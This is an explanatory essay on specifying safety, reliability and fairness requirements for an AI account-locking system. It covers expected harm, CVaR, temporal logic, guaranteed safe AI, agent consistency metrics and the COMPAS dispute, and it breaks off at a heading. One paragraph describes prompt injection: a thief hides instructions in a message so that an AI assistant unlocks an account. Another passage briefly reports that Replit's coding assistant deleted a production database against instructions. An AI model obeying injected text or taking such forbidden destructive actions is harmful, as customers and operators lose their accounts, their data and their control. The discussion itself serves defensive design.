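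Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating these probabilities is an open problem for machine learning, because developers design how a model learns rather than what it learns. A company could also avoid responsibility for difficult cases by defining the operating conditions narrowly enough to exclude them all, so its requirement should also specify what the system does with those cases, such as passing them to an employee.

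### Safety and value alignment

AI researchers often use "safety" to mean value alignment, which is designing systems whose goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf thinks this is a mistake, because engineers call what people want a system to do a system requirement, whereas safety concerns the harm the system may do to others even when it does exactly what its owners want. For example, a self-driving car may have a system requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn. Under the matching safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner harder than a stated limit.

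The difference matters when the owner and the victim are different people. Suppose the company wants to pay fewer refunds for stolen money. A system that served this aim perfectly would lock accounts on the slightest suspicion, because lockouts harm customers rather than the company.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety differently, to include alignment with human values. A system that fully shared those values would presumably care about locked-out customers too. Khlaaf argues, however, that even a well-intentioned specification can have harmful effects that nobody foresaw, so engineers still need a separate risk assessment. That argument is convincing whichever definition of safety one prefers.

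### Average harm and the worst cases

The simplest limit applies to expected harm, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all harms:

Σ P(harm i) × severity(i) ≤ limit.

Suppose the company rates a missed takeover at 100 units of harm and a wrongful lock at 10. The 69 missed takeovers and 119 wrongful locks in the example add up to 8,090 units, or 4.05 per session, so the system narrowly fails a limit of 4. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 would reduce missed takeovers to 24 and the average harm to 3.82, so the system would pass, but it would wrongly lock 524 sessions. This result depends on the company's judgment that ten wrongful locks are as bad as one missed takeover.

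Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that if the severity of a harm is fixed, limiting its frequency is enough. The company could then cap the share of takeovers it misses. But thefts vary in size, and limiting the average loss doesn't rule out rare disasters. A 1% chance of losing 100 and a 0.01% chance of losing 10,000 both have an expected loss of 1.

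Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, can distinguish them. It is the average loss in the worst share α of cases, and the company chooses α.

| | 1% chance of losing 100 | 0.01% chance of losing 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all cases | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Average over the worst 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average over the worst 0.01% | 100 | 10,000 |

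For the larger loss, the worst 0.1% of cases consist of the 0.01% that lose 10,000 and another 0.09% that lose nothing, so the average loss is 1,000. The choice of α matters because the two risks look identical at 1%. A simple percentile, the smallest loss that at most 0.1% of cases exceed, can be misleading. It is 100 for the smaller loss and zero for the larger one, because only 0.01% of cases lose 10,000.

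The company might require that the average loss in the worst 0.1% of suspicious sessions be at most €5,000. In the example, the worst 0.1% of the 2,000 sessions is two sessions, far too few for a reliable estimate. The company would need much more data, or a model of how large thefts can get.

### Decisions and rules over time

Many systems make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. The account system might ask for a code, delay a payment, lock the account or unlock it, and what it learns depends on what it did before. Researchers often model such problems as a Markov decision process. At each step t the system is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, earns a reward r and moves to a new state with some probability. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c and a budget d. The designer looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that will

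maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where E is the expected value and the sums run over a stated period.

For example, the reward could be the money saved from thieves, the cost could be the hours an honest customer spends locked out, and the budget could be half an hour per customer per year. No amount of prevented theft would then justify exceeding the budget, whereas a large enough saving could if the company instead subtracted a penalty for lockouts from the reward. But the budget only limits the average, so the system could meet it by locking out one honest customer in a hundred for 50 hours and never locking out the others.

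Some things should never happen at all. Computer scientists write such rules in temporal logic, where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment":

G (locked → no transfer)

G (locked → F reviewed)

Computer scientists call the rule against transfers from locked accounts a safety property. If the system breaks the rule, it does so at an exact moment, and the log up to that moment proves the violation. The rule that somebody eventually reviews every lock is a liveness property, which says that something good must eventually happen. No finite log can prove that this rule was broken, because the review might still happen later. If the company changes "eventually" to "within four hours", the rule becomes a safety property, which an auditor can check.

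The company needs both rules, because a system that locked every account forever would never allow a forbidden transfer. "Safety property" is a technical term and need not involve harm. For example, a rule that the login page always displays the company's logo is a safety property.

Ordinary software can enforce the rule on transfers, but a rule about thieves depends on an uncertain risk score. Here the company can limit the probability of a violation instead:

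P(a thief takes more than €10,000 from a session left open, within a year) ≤ 0.01.

A safety requirement needs to state the period its probability covers. If the chance of a theft is one in a million per suspicious session and there are 100,000 such sessions a year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 9.5%, if the thefts are independent.

### Small changes in the input

A requirement can also demand that similar inputs get similar outputs. If R is the risk score, then for every session x within the operating conditions, and every altered version x′ within a distance δ of it,

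|R(x′) − R(x)| ≤ ε.

The company might require that the score change by at most 0.05 after a browser update or a ten-minute shift in login time. This requirement resembles Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness, except that it compares two versions of one session instead of two people. As with individual fairness, a fixed threshold tends to violate the requirement, and a useless system can satisfy it.

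Some small changes should matter, such as one different digit in the payee's account number. The company therefore has to decide which changes are harmless before it can define the distance.

### When the probabilities are unknown

The limits on averages, tails and probabilities all assume that the company knows how likely each loss is. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) also covers cases where it doesn't, by defining safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. A harm is an unwanted outcome that causes people a loss above some threshold, so a bad film recommendation typically doesn't count. Risk is the expected loss when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that somebody could in principle obtain, and it leaves the probabilities partly or wholly unknown.

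Developers usually train a model by minimising its average error on m examples:

(1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for example i, yᵢ is the correct answer and L is a penalty for the difference. This reduces risk, but Varshney and Alemzadeh explain why it doesn't secure safety. The training examples may come from a different population than the cases the system will meet, as when thieves adopt a new method. Even if the population is the same, some kinds of cases may be so rare that the training data contain none. The model's answers there reflect its built-in assumptions, not evidence.

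Averages also rely on large numbers of decisions, so a system that makes only a few important ones can do far more harm in those few than its average suggests. Finally, the penalty L typically measures a distance between numbers rather than harm to people. Missing an account takeover may count the same whether the account holds €5 or somebody's life savings.

One of their remedies is a safety reserve, like the extra strength engineers build into a bridge. Let θ stand for something the designer doesn't know, such as the share of takeovers among next year's sessions. Let R(h, θ) now denote the model's risk, and R*(θ) the lowest risk any available model could achieve if θ were known. The designer limits the largest value of R(h, θ)/R*(θ) over all plausible values of θ. The model's risk then stays reasonably close to the lowest achievable, whichever of those values is true. This protects only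 against possibilities the designer thought to include.

Varshney and Alemzadeh use a similar ratio for fairness, capping the risk of harm to a protected group at, for example, 5/4 of the risk to others. With the ratings above, the account system causes 4.35 units of harm per session in region A and 3.74 in region B. The ratio is 1.16, so the system passes despite its large gap in wrongful locks. It passes because missed takeovers make up most of the harm, and the two regions have almost the same number of them.

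The definition is incomplete as a requirement because "minimise" doesn't specify how much risk or uncertainty is acceptable. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that society sets such limits differently in different fields, tolerating far more deaths from cars than from commercial aircraft.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of safety-critical AI should establish a limit on harm mathematically, because tests can miss serious failures. It notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

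The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't. For account locking, the world model would describe what thieves and customers can do and how money moves, and the specification could be any of the limits above.

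Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide if somebody managed to write them.

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judge the system by intuition |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
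| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |

"No transfer leaves a locked account" is at level 3. "The system never harms a customer" is much harder to formalise, because people disagree about borderline cases of harm. The company could substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a system optimised to reduce complaints might just make it difficult to complain.

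The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. In a simple case, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proved property should hold in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

Critics doubt that anyone can model the world or harm well enough. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs concern symbols, not physical things. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but this could not show whether a transistor would fail or the landing would succeed. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Zac Hatfield-Dodds,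 in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that any specification of harm must be incomplete.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a safety proof may only need the model to predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. For the virus, she would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and reject it if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a body. She would specify which states a particular system must avoid instead of defining harm in general, and monitor the running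 system for signs that the model is wrong. She concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

Her reply works best where a cautious model still leaves room for useful action, which may not be the case for account locking. If the model's only assumption is that anyone with the right password might be a thief, the only policy that can be proved safe is to lock everyone out. Assuming that thieves never have the customer's phone would allow a more useful policy, but the guarantee would fail against a thief who stole the phone. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage for an auditor, who can challenge the assumption about phones, but stating the assumption doesn't make it true.

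The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled a plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical infrastructure sites.

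Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. It has also moved away from its original aim of building consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", because timely international agreement has become less likely. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, since software is easier to model than people or viruses. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including attacks on a helicopter.

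Ammann expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats writing specifications as a research problem, separate from building systems that meet them and verifying that they do. Bloomfield and Rushby consider guaranteed safe AI speculative and would rather surround AI components with simpler systems that guard against their failures.

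One form of specification Ammann suggests is a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Without the account system, all 300 takeovers in the example would go ahead, compared with 69 now. The system therefore prevents 231 thefts, but it also wrongly locks 119 innocent sessions, a harm that would not occur without it. The company still has to decide whether the comparison applies to customers as a whole or to each customer.

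### Accidents and attacks

Attackers choose their actions, so a requirement that suits accidents may fail against them. Lin and colleagues therefore define safety as avoiding unintended harm, and security as withstanding intentional attacks. They illustrate the difference with a corrupted message. If noise on the line caused the damage, a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, will usually reveal it. But an attacker who alters the message can recalculate the checksum, so the sender needs an authentication code, which nobody can calculate without a secret key.

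Khlaaf instead defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. Suppose a thief makes suspicious login attempts to get the system to lock a customer out. Lin and colleagues would call this a security problem because it is intentional. Khlaaf would count the harm to the customer as a safety matter and the attack as one kind of hazard that leads to it. Her approach is convenient for listing harms, since the customer suffers the same lockout whether or not anyone intended it, but intent still matters when the company chooses the formula.

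For accidents, the company can often estimate a probability from past cases. For attacks, it should consider the best strategy available to the attacker:

P(the thief succeeds using strategy a) ≤ limit, for every strategy a in the set A.

The set A is the threat model, which defines what the attacker can do. It might include thieves who know the password and can imitate the customer's usual device, but exclude those who hold the customer's phone. The system's true positive rate of 66% in B applies to past thieves. If future thieves learn to keep their scores below 0.50, the system could miss all 100 takeovers.

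Attackers can also manipulate systems that use language models through the text those systems read. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a tool's output often becomes part of the model's working text, where it can influence all later reasoning. If an AI assistant handles requests to unlock accounts, a thief could hide instructions in a message it reads. The paper proposes finding such hazards with STPA and then enforcing limits on where information may flow. The company could require that text from people who haven't proved their identity never reach the component that unlocks accounts.

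Measures against accidents and attacks can also conflict. An honest customer would benefit from knowing exactly why the system locked the account, but a thief could use the same explanation to avoid triggering the lock. Singhal points out that safety work can pause once society tolerates the remaining risk, at least until conditions change, but security work cannot because attackers keep adapting. The company should therefore state how often it will revise the threat model and who may decide that the current one is good enough.

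## Writing a reliability requirement

The account-locking system might meet its fairness and safety limits in January but miss them in March. A reliability requirement states how dependably the system must do its job, for how long and under what conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

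The definition of failure affects every number that follows. The 69 takeovers the system misses are failures if its job is to stop takeovers, but not if its job is only to calculate a risk score and lock accounts at the threshold. The company should probably count missed takeovers, which matter to customers, separately from malfunctions such as crashes, which engineers can fix.

### Failures per use and per hour

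Some equipment, such as an airbag, is needed only when something goes wrong. Engineers measure its **probability of failure on demand**, which is the number of failures divided by the number of times it was needed. For the account system, a demand is a takeover. The system failed on 69 of 300 takeovers, so the probability is 23%.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use a scale that is convenient for very reliable systems. A system that succeeds with probability p has k "nines" of reliability, where

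k = −log₁₀(1 − p).

A success probability of 90% is one nine, and 99.99% is four nines. The account system stops 77% of takeovers, or about 0.6 nines. To reach two nines (99%), it could miss only 3 of the 300 takeovers.

Other systems run continuously. Their failure rate λ is the number of failures per hour, or per some other unit of exposure such as a mile driven. The survival function R(t) is the probability that the system runs until time t without failing. If the failure rate is constant,

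R(t) = e^(−λt).

Suppose the account system crashes on average once per 1,000 hours. Its chance of getting through a 30-day month without a crash is e^(−0.72), or 49%. Its chance of lasting 1,000 hours, the average time between crashes, is only 37%.

**Availability** is the share of time that the system is working:

availability = average running time / (average running time + average repair time).

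If each crash takes half an hour to fix, availability is 1,000/1,000.5, or about 99.95%. A system can therefore have an even chance of crashing in any given month and still be available nearly all the time. The harm from a crash depends on what happens during it, and half an hour without risk scores could be harmful if the login page lets everybody in unchecked.

All these figures also depend on how often each condition occurs in use, which engineers call the operational profile:

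P(failure) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure | condition).

The system misses 17.5% of takeovers in region A and 34% in B. Two thirds of takeovers happen in A, so it misses 23% overall. If thieves changed their targets and two thirds of takeovers happened in B, the overall miss rate would rise to 28.5%, even though the system hadn't changed. A test that drew half its takeovers from each region would give about 26%, which is wrong in both situations. The company therefore has to weight its test results by the conditions it expects, and update the weights when those conditions change.

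### Failure rates that change and failures that coincide

The formula e^(−λt) assumes that a system that has run for a year is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. This is rarely true of a system that learns from data, because thieves invent new methods, customers buy new phones and the company retrains the model.

Pan and colleagues show how much the rate can change, using records from four companies that tested self-driving cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019. The cars left autonomous mode 479 times. Waymo had 224 of these events and Zoox had 58, but Waymo drove much further, so its rate was lower, at 0.083 per thousand miles compared with 0.593 for Zoox. The rate fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% a month at Pony AI, so a constant rate would describe neither company well.

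Waymo's rate seemed to fall by 2% a month, but Pan and colleagues could not distinguish this trend from no change after correcting for extra variation in the monthly counts. The counts varied about twice as much as expected under the Poisson model, a standard model of independent events. Without the correction, that model makes the trend look like weak evidence of progress. Account takeovers probably come in clusters too, since attackers can use one new trick to defeat the system many times in a week.

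Independence also matters when engineers add a backup. Suppose the company runs two detectors that each miss 10% of takeovers. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of takeovers. If they learned from the same records, they may miss the same unusual takeovers, and both could miss as many as 10%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools, often failed together when built on the same model. They advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently.

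Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that the classical definition of reliability doesn't transfer directly to agents. An agent may get the right result by a forbidden route, so it's unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance all the websites and instructions an agent will encounter, so there is no fixed profile of inputs to weight by. Pan and colleagues are more optimistic about the classical methods, provided that engineers first specify the failures, conditions and exposure for each system. The classical measures suit the account system well because it has one narrow job, but they are much harder to apply to an assistant that does whatever its users ask.

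For generative models, Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. In their view, a model behaves reliably when it detects a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a person. A model's reasoning is difficult to check because, as they acknowledge, the reasoning it writes down may not be what produced its answer.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

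Rabanser and colleagues looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car making handle reliability, and found four recurring concerns. They want a system to behave the same way each time (consistency), to cope with changed conditions (robustness), to recognise when it is likely to fail (predictability) and to limit the harm when it does (safety). They turn these into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the most important measures are:

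| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)², where pₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed and T is the number of tasks |
| Prompt robustness | accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on the original tasks, capped at 1 |
| Calibration | 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × \|success rate in band b − average confidence in band b\|, where band b holds n_b of the N answers |
| Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
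| Safety | 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation |

**Outcome consistency** is 1 for a task that the agent always solves or never solves, and 0 for one that it solves half the time. An agent that fails at everything gets a perfect score, so a company should pair any consistency requirement with a minimum success rate. The formula also overestimates consistency when there are few runs. If an agent solves each task with probability one half, its true consistency is 0, but five runs per task will give 0.2 on average. Other metrics compare the agent's actions and costs from run to run, since an agent that acts differently each time is harder to audit.

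**Prompt robustness** measures whether an agent's accuracy depends on how tasks are worded. It is the agent's accuracy on reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the original ones, so a much less useful agent can score higher. An agent that solves 40% of tasks however they are worded scores 1, while one that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues use similar ratios for technical faults and for changes in data formats.

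**Calibration** matters for reliability because people use a system's stated confidence to decide whether to act on its answer or check it. A reliable system should also stay calibrated from month to month. But the formula weights errors by the number of cases, so a serious problem with rare events can barely change the score. For example, counting the 20 unreported takeovers in B lowers B's calibration only from 1 to 0.98.

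**Discrimination** is how well the scores separate takeovers from innocent sessions. Scores that all equal the base rate are perfectly calibrated but don't help in choosing which cases to check. The account system's risk scores are more informative. A randomly chosen takeover scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent session 85% of the time, and the same 12% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues also use the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, because better calibration and better discrimination both raise it.

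Safety is based on expected harm, with severity set at 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a severe one. An agent that sometimes misnames a folder does far less harm than Replit's coding assistant did when it deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging can hide rare disasters. An agent that causes severe harm in 1% of its tasks has a safety score of 0.99, which is higher than most agents' scores on the other three measures, so including it would typically raise the average. Princeton's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists scores on one benchmark of 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness, which average 0.79. Adding a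 safety score of 0.99 would raise that average to 0.84.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint. But the safety score is itself an average, so a company also needs a separate limit on severe violations.

### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent always fails on particular tasks or fails unpredictably. For example, two agents could each succeed on 90% of runs, but one always solves the same 90% of tasks and never the rest, while the other has a 90% chance of solving any task on each run.

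| | Always solves the same 90% of tasks | Has a 90% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Success on all of eight runs | 90% | 43% |
| Success on at least one of eight runs | 90% | almost 100% |

Researchers call the probability of succeeding on all of k runs pass^k, and the probability of succeeding at least once pass@k. If a task has success probability p, they are

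pass^k = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can check the answers and keep a good one, as a programmer can when code comes with tests. Pass^k is more relevant when every run has consequences. If an agent handles requests to unlock accounts, the company can't try eight times and keep the best result, because a single wrong decision may let a thief in.

Rabanser and colleagues prefer the agent with predictable failures, since engineers can investigate the failing tasks and put safeguards around them. This advantage depends on someone identifying those tasks. Until then, a customer whose request falls in the failing 10% won't get help however often they ask, while the inconsistent agent will probably help them on the second attempt.

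Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why analysts have to calculate these measures for each task before averaging. If they started from the overall rate of 90%, they would get 0.9⁸, or 43%, for both agents. For a task with c successes in N runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

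C(c, k) / C(N, k).

If four of five runs succeed, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate gives 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because it also pairs each successful run with itself.

Running the same tasks repeatedly is also no substitute for testing more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the success rate, but allowing for differences between tasks raises it to 7.3.

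### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require skills such as web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

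Each agent attempted each task five times. The experimenters set the model's temperature, which controls random variation in the output, to zero where the model allowed it. They also gave the agents five rewordings of every task, with typos and abbreviations like those real users make. They changed details such as date formats and field names, and in another test they introduced faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked the transcripts for broken rules.

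Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, and recent models broke far fewer rules. Their most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Consistency barely improved. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Many models got better at estimating how often they would fail, but not at predicting when they would fail.

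Most agents handled technical faults almost perfectly, but some made mistakes when an instruction was reworded. The test's design may partly explain the result for faults. Each faulty call had three chances to recover, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of all calls failed permanently.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks they used cover a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A different scaffold might give different results. Their safety scores rely on a language model's judgment, which may be unreliable, and their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They set the temperature to zero, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The τ-bench results are especially uncertain because each of the 26 tasks counts for almost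 four percentage points.

### Newer models are more consistent

More recent measurements suggest that consistency has started to improve. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A run counted as a success only if the agent left the database in exactly the right state. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both newer than any model in Rabanser and colleagues' experiment.

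| Model | Success on a single run | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times | Share of tasks solved once that were solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 | 28% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 285 | 70 | 25% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but there were nearly twice as many tasks that it solved on all 20 attempts. It also failed more consistently, with 147 tasks it never solved, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model with freely available weights, solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but rarely solved a task on all 20 attempts. A company that compared only single-run success would consider Kimi-K3 almost equal to GPT-6 Astra.

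Training can also improve consistency. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful runs, to raise the small model Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on a single run from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after this training and found that both versions could solve almost the same number of tasks at least once in 20 attempts. The training seems to have made the model better at repeating solutions it could already find, rather than at finding new ones.

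Other recent tests still show plenty of inconsistency. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of agent configurations finished a task in some runs but not in others. Inconsistency also depends on the kind of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of one set of tasks, and all three times on 31%. GPT-6 Astra had no such gap on a different set.

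Failures are also easy to overlook if a company waits for an error message. Li and colleagues analyzed 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that 81% ended normally after the agent had tried to change a record.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. An agent that always succeeds, however, is automatically consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue against ignoring reliability while waiting for more capable models, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

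The mathematics partly supports both sides. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². With a success rate of 66.5%, like that of Claude Opus 5, consistency could be anywhere from 0.11 to almost 1, so it is well worth measuring. At 90% the minimum is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96, which leaves little room for inconsistency. For consistency, the objection therefore gets stronger as accuracy rises. It is weaker for robustness, because an agent can do well on a benchmark and badly when users phrase their requests differently. GPT-6 Astra was also less accurate than GPT-5.4 but much more consistent, so accuracy and consistency don't always improve together.

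In response to the objection that reliability isn't always desirable, Rabanser and colleagues let users drop or reweight any dimension, such as consistency, that doesn't suit the application. A brainstorming tool, for example, would be nearly useless if it produced the same ideas every time.

### A requirement for the account system

The reliability an agent needs depends on how much it does alone. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant to an employee who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody checks it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for each before testing, so that nobody can choose a standard the system happens to meet.

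Suppose the company also uses an AI assistant to handle requests to unlock accounts. Its requirements might be:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Failure on demand | In each calendar month, the system misses at most 20% of takeovers, weighted by that month's mix of regions |
| Availability | Risk scores are available at least 99.9% of the time, and no outage lasts longer than 15 minutes |
| Calibration | In each region, takeovers among sessions left open exceed the number that the scores predict by at most 25% |
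| Repeated success | The assistant handles at least 95% of sampled requests correctly in all five test runs |
| Prompt robustness | The assistant's success rate on reworded requests is at least 98% of its rate on the originals |
| Severe violations | In no test run does the assistant unlock an account for somebody who hasn't proved their identity |

The current system misses 23% of takeovers, which exceeds the limit on failure on demand. It also exceeds the calibration limit in B, where the 54 missed takeovers, including 20 unreported ones, are 59% more than the predicted 34. Its availability of 99.95% is high enough, but its half-hour outages are too long. If the company retrains the model to fix these problems, it will have to repeat the affected tests, because the old results are for a system it no longer uses.

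## Finding out which fairness requirements contradict each other

Before testing a system against several fairness requirements, a company should find out whether any system could meet them all. Often no system can, a problem that became widely known through an argument over an American court tool called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend, and judges see the rating when they decide who must wait for trial in jail. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people, after comparing scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. Among defendants with no new arrest in the following two years, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk 1.9 times as often as white defendants, according to *Escaping the Impossibility of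 Fairness* (Green, 2022).

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for Black and white defendants. Northpointe called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" when groups have different distributions of scores. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey for Communications of the ACM, explains that the two sides disagreed about which measurement reveals bias but hardly about the data. ProPublica had shown that COMPAS violated separation, and Northpointe had shown that it roughly satisfied sufficiency.

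The account-locking system could cause the same dispute, because it locks out innocent customers 2.8 times as often in region A as in region B but has equal precision in both.

### Yes-or-no decisions

In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova published a proof that these two measurements must usually disagree. It rests on an identity that holds in any group. If p is the base rate, PPV the precision, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates, then

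FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The identity follows simply from counting locks in two ways. Justified locks make up p × TPR of all sessions. At a precision of 66%, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV = 34/66 = 0.515 wrongful locks for each justified one. Multiplying the two gives wrongful locks as a share of all sessions, and dividing by 1 − p, the share of sessions that are innocent, gives the false positive rate. This is 0.25 × 0.515 × 0.825 = 10.6% in A and 0.111 × 0.515 × 0.66 = 3.8% in B.

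The factor p/(1 − p) is 2.25 times as large in A as in B, and it depends on how common takeovers are, not on the system. If the company equalised precision and the true positive rate, innocent customers in A would still be locked out 2.25 times as often as those in B. The company could instead lock 66% of takeovers and 3.8% of innocent sessions in both regions. Precision would then rise to 81% in A and stay at 66% in B, so a locked customer in B would be much more likely to be innocent than one in A.

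There are two exceptions, because a system satisfies the identity trivially if it catches no takeovers or if it never locks an innocent session. For example, a system that locked half the takeovers in each region and nothing else would have the same error rates and 100% precision in every region. It would still violate sufficiency, because 11.1% of the sessions left open in A would be takeovers, compared with 5.3% in B.

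### Risk scores

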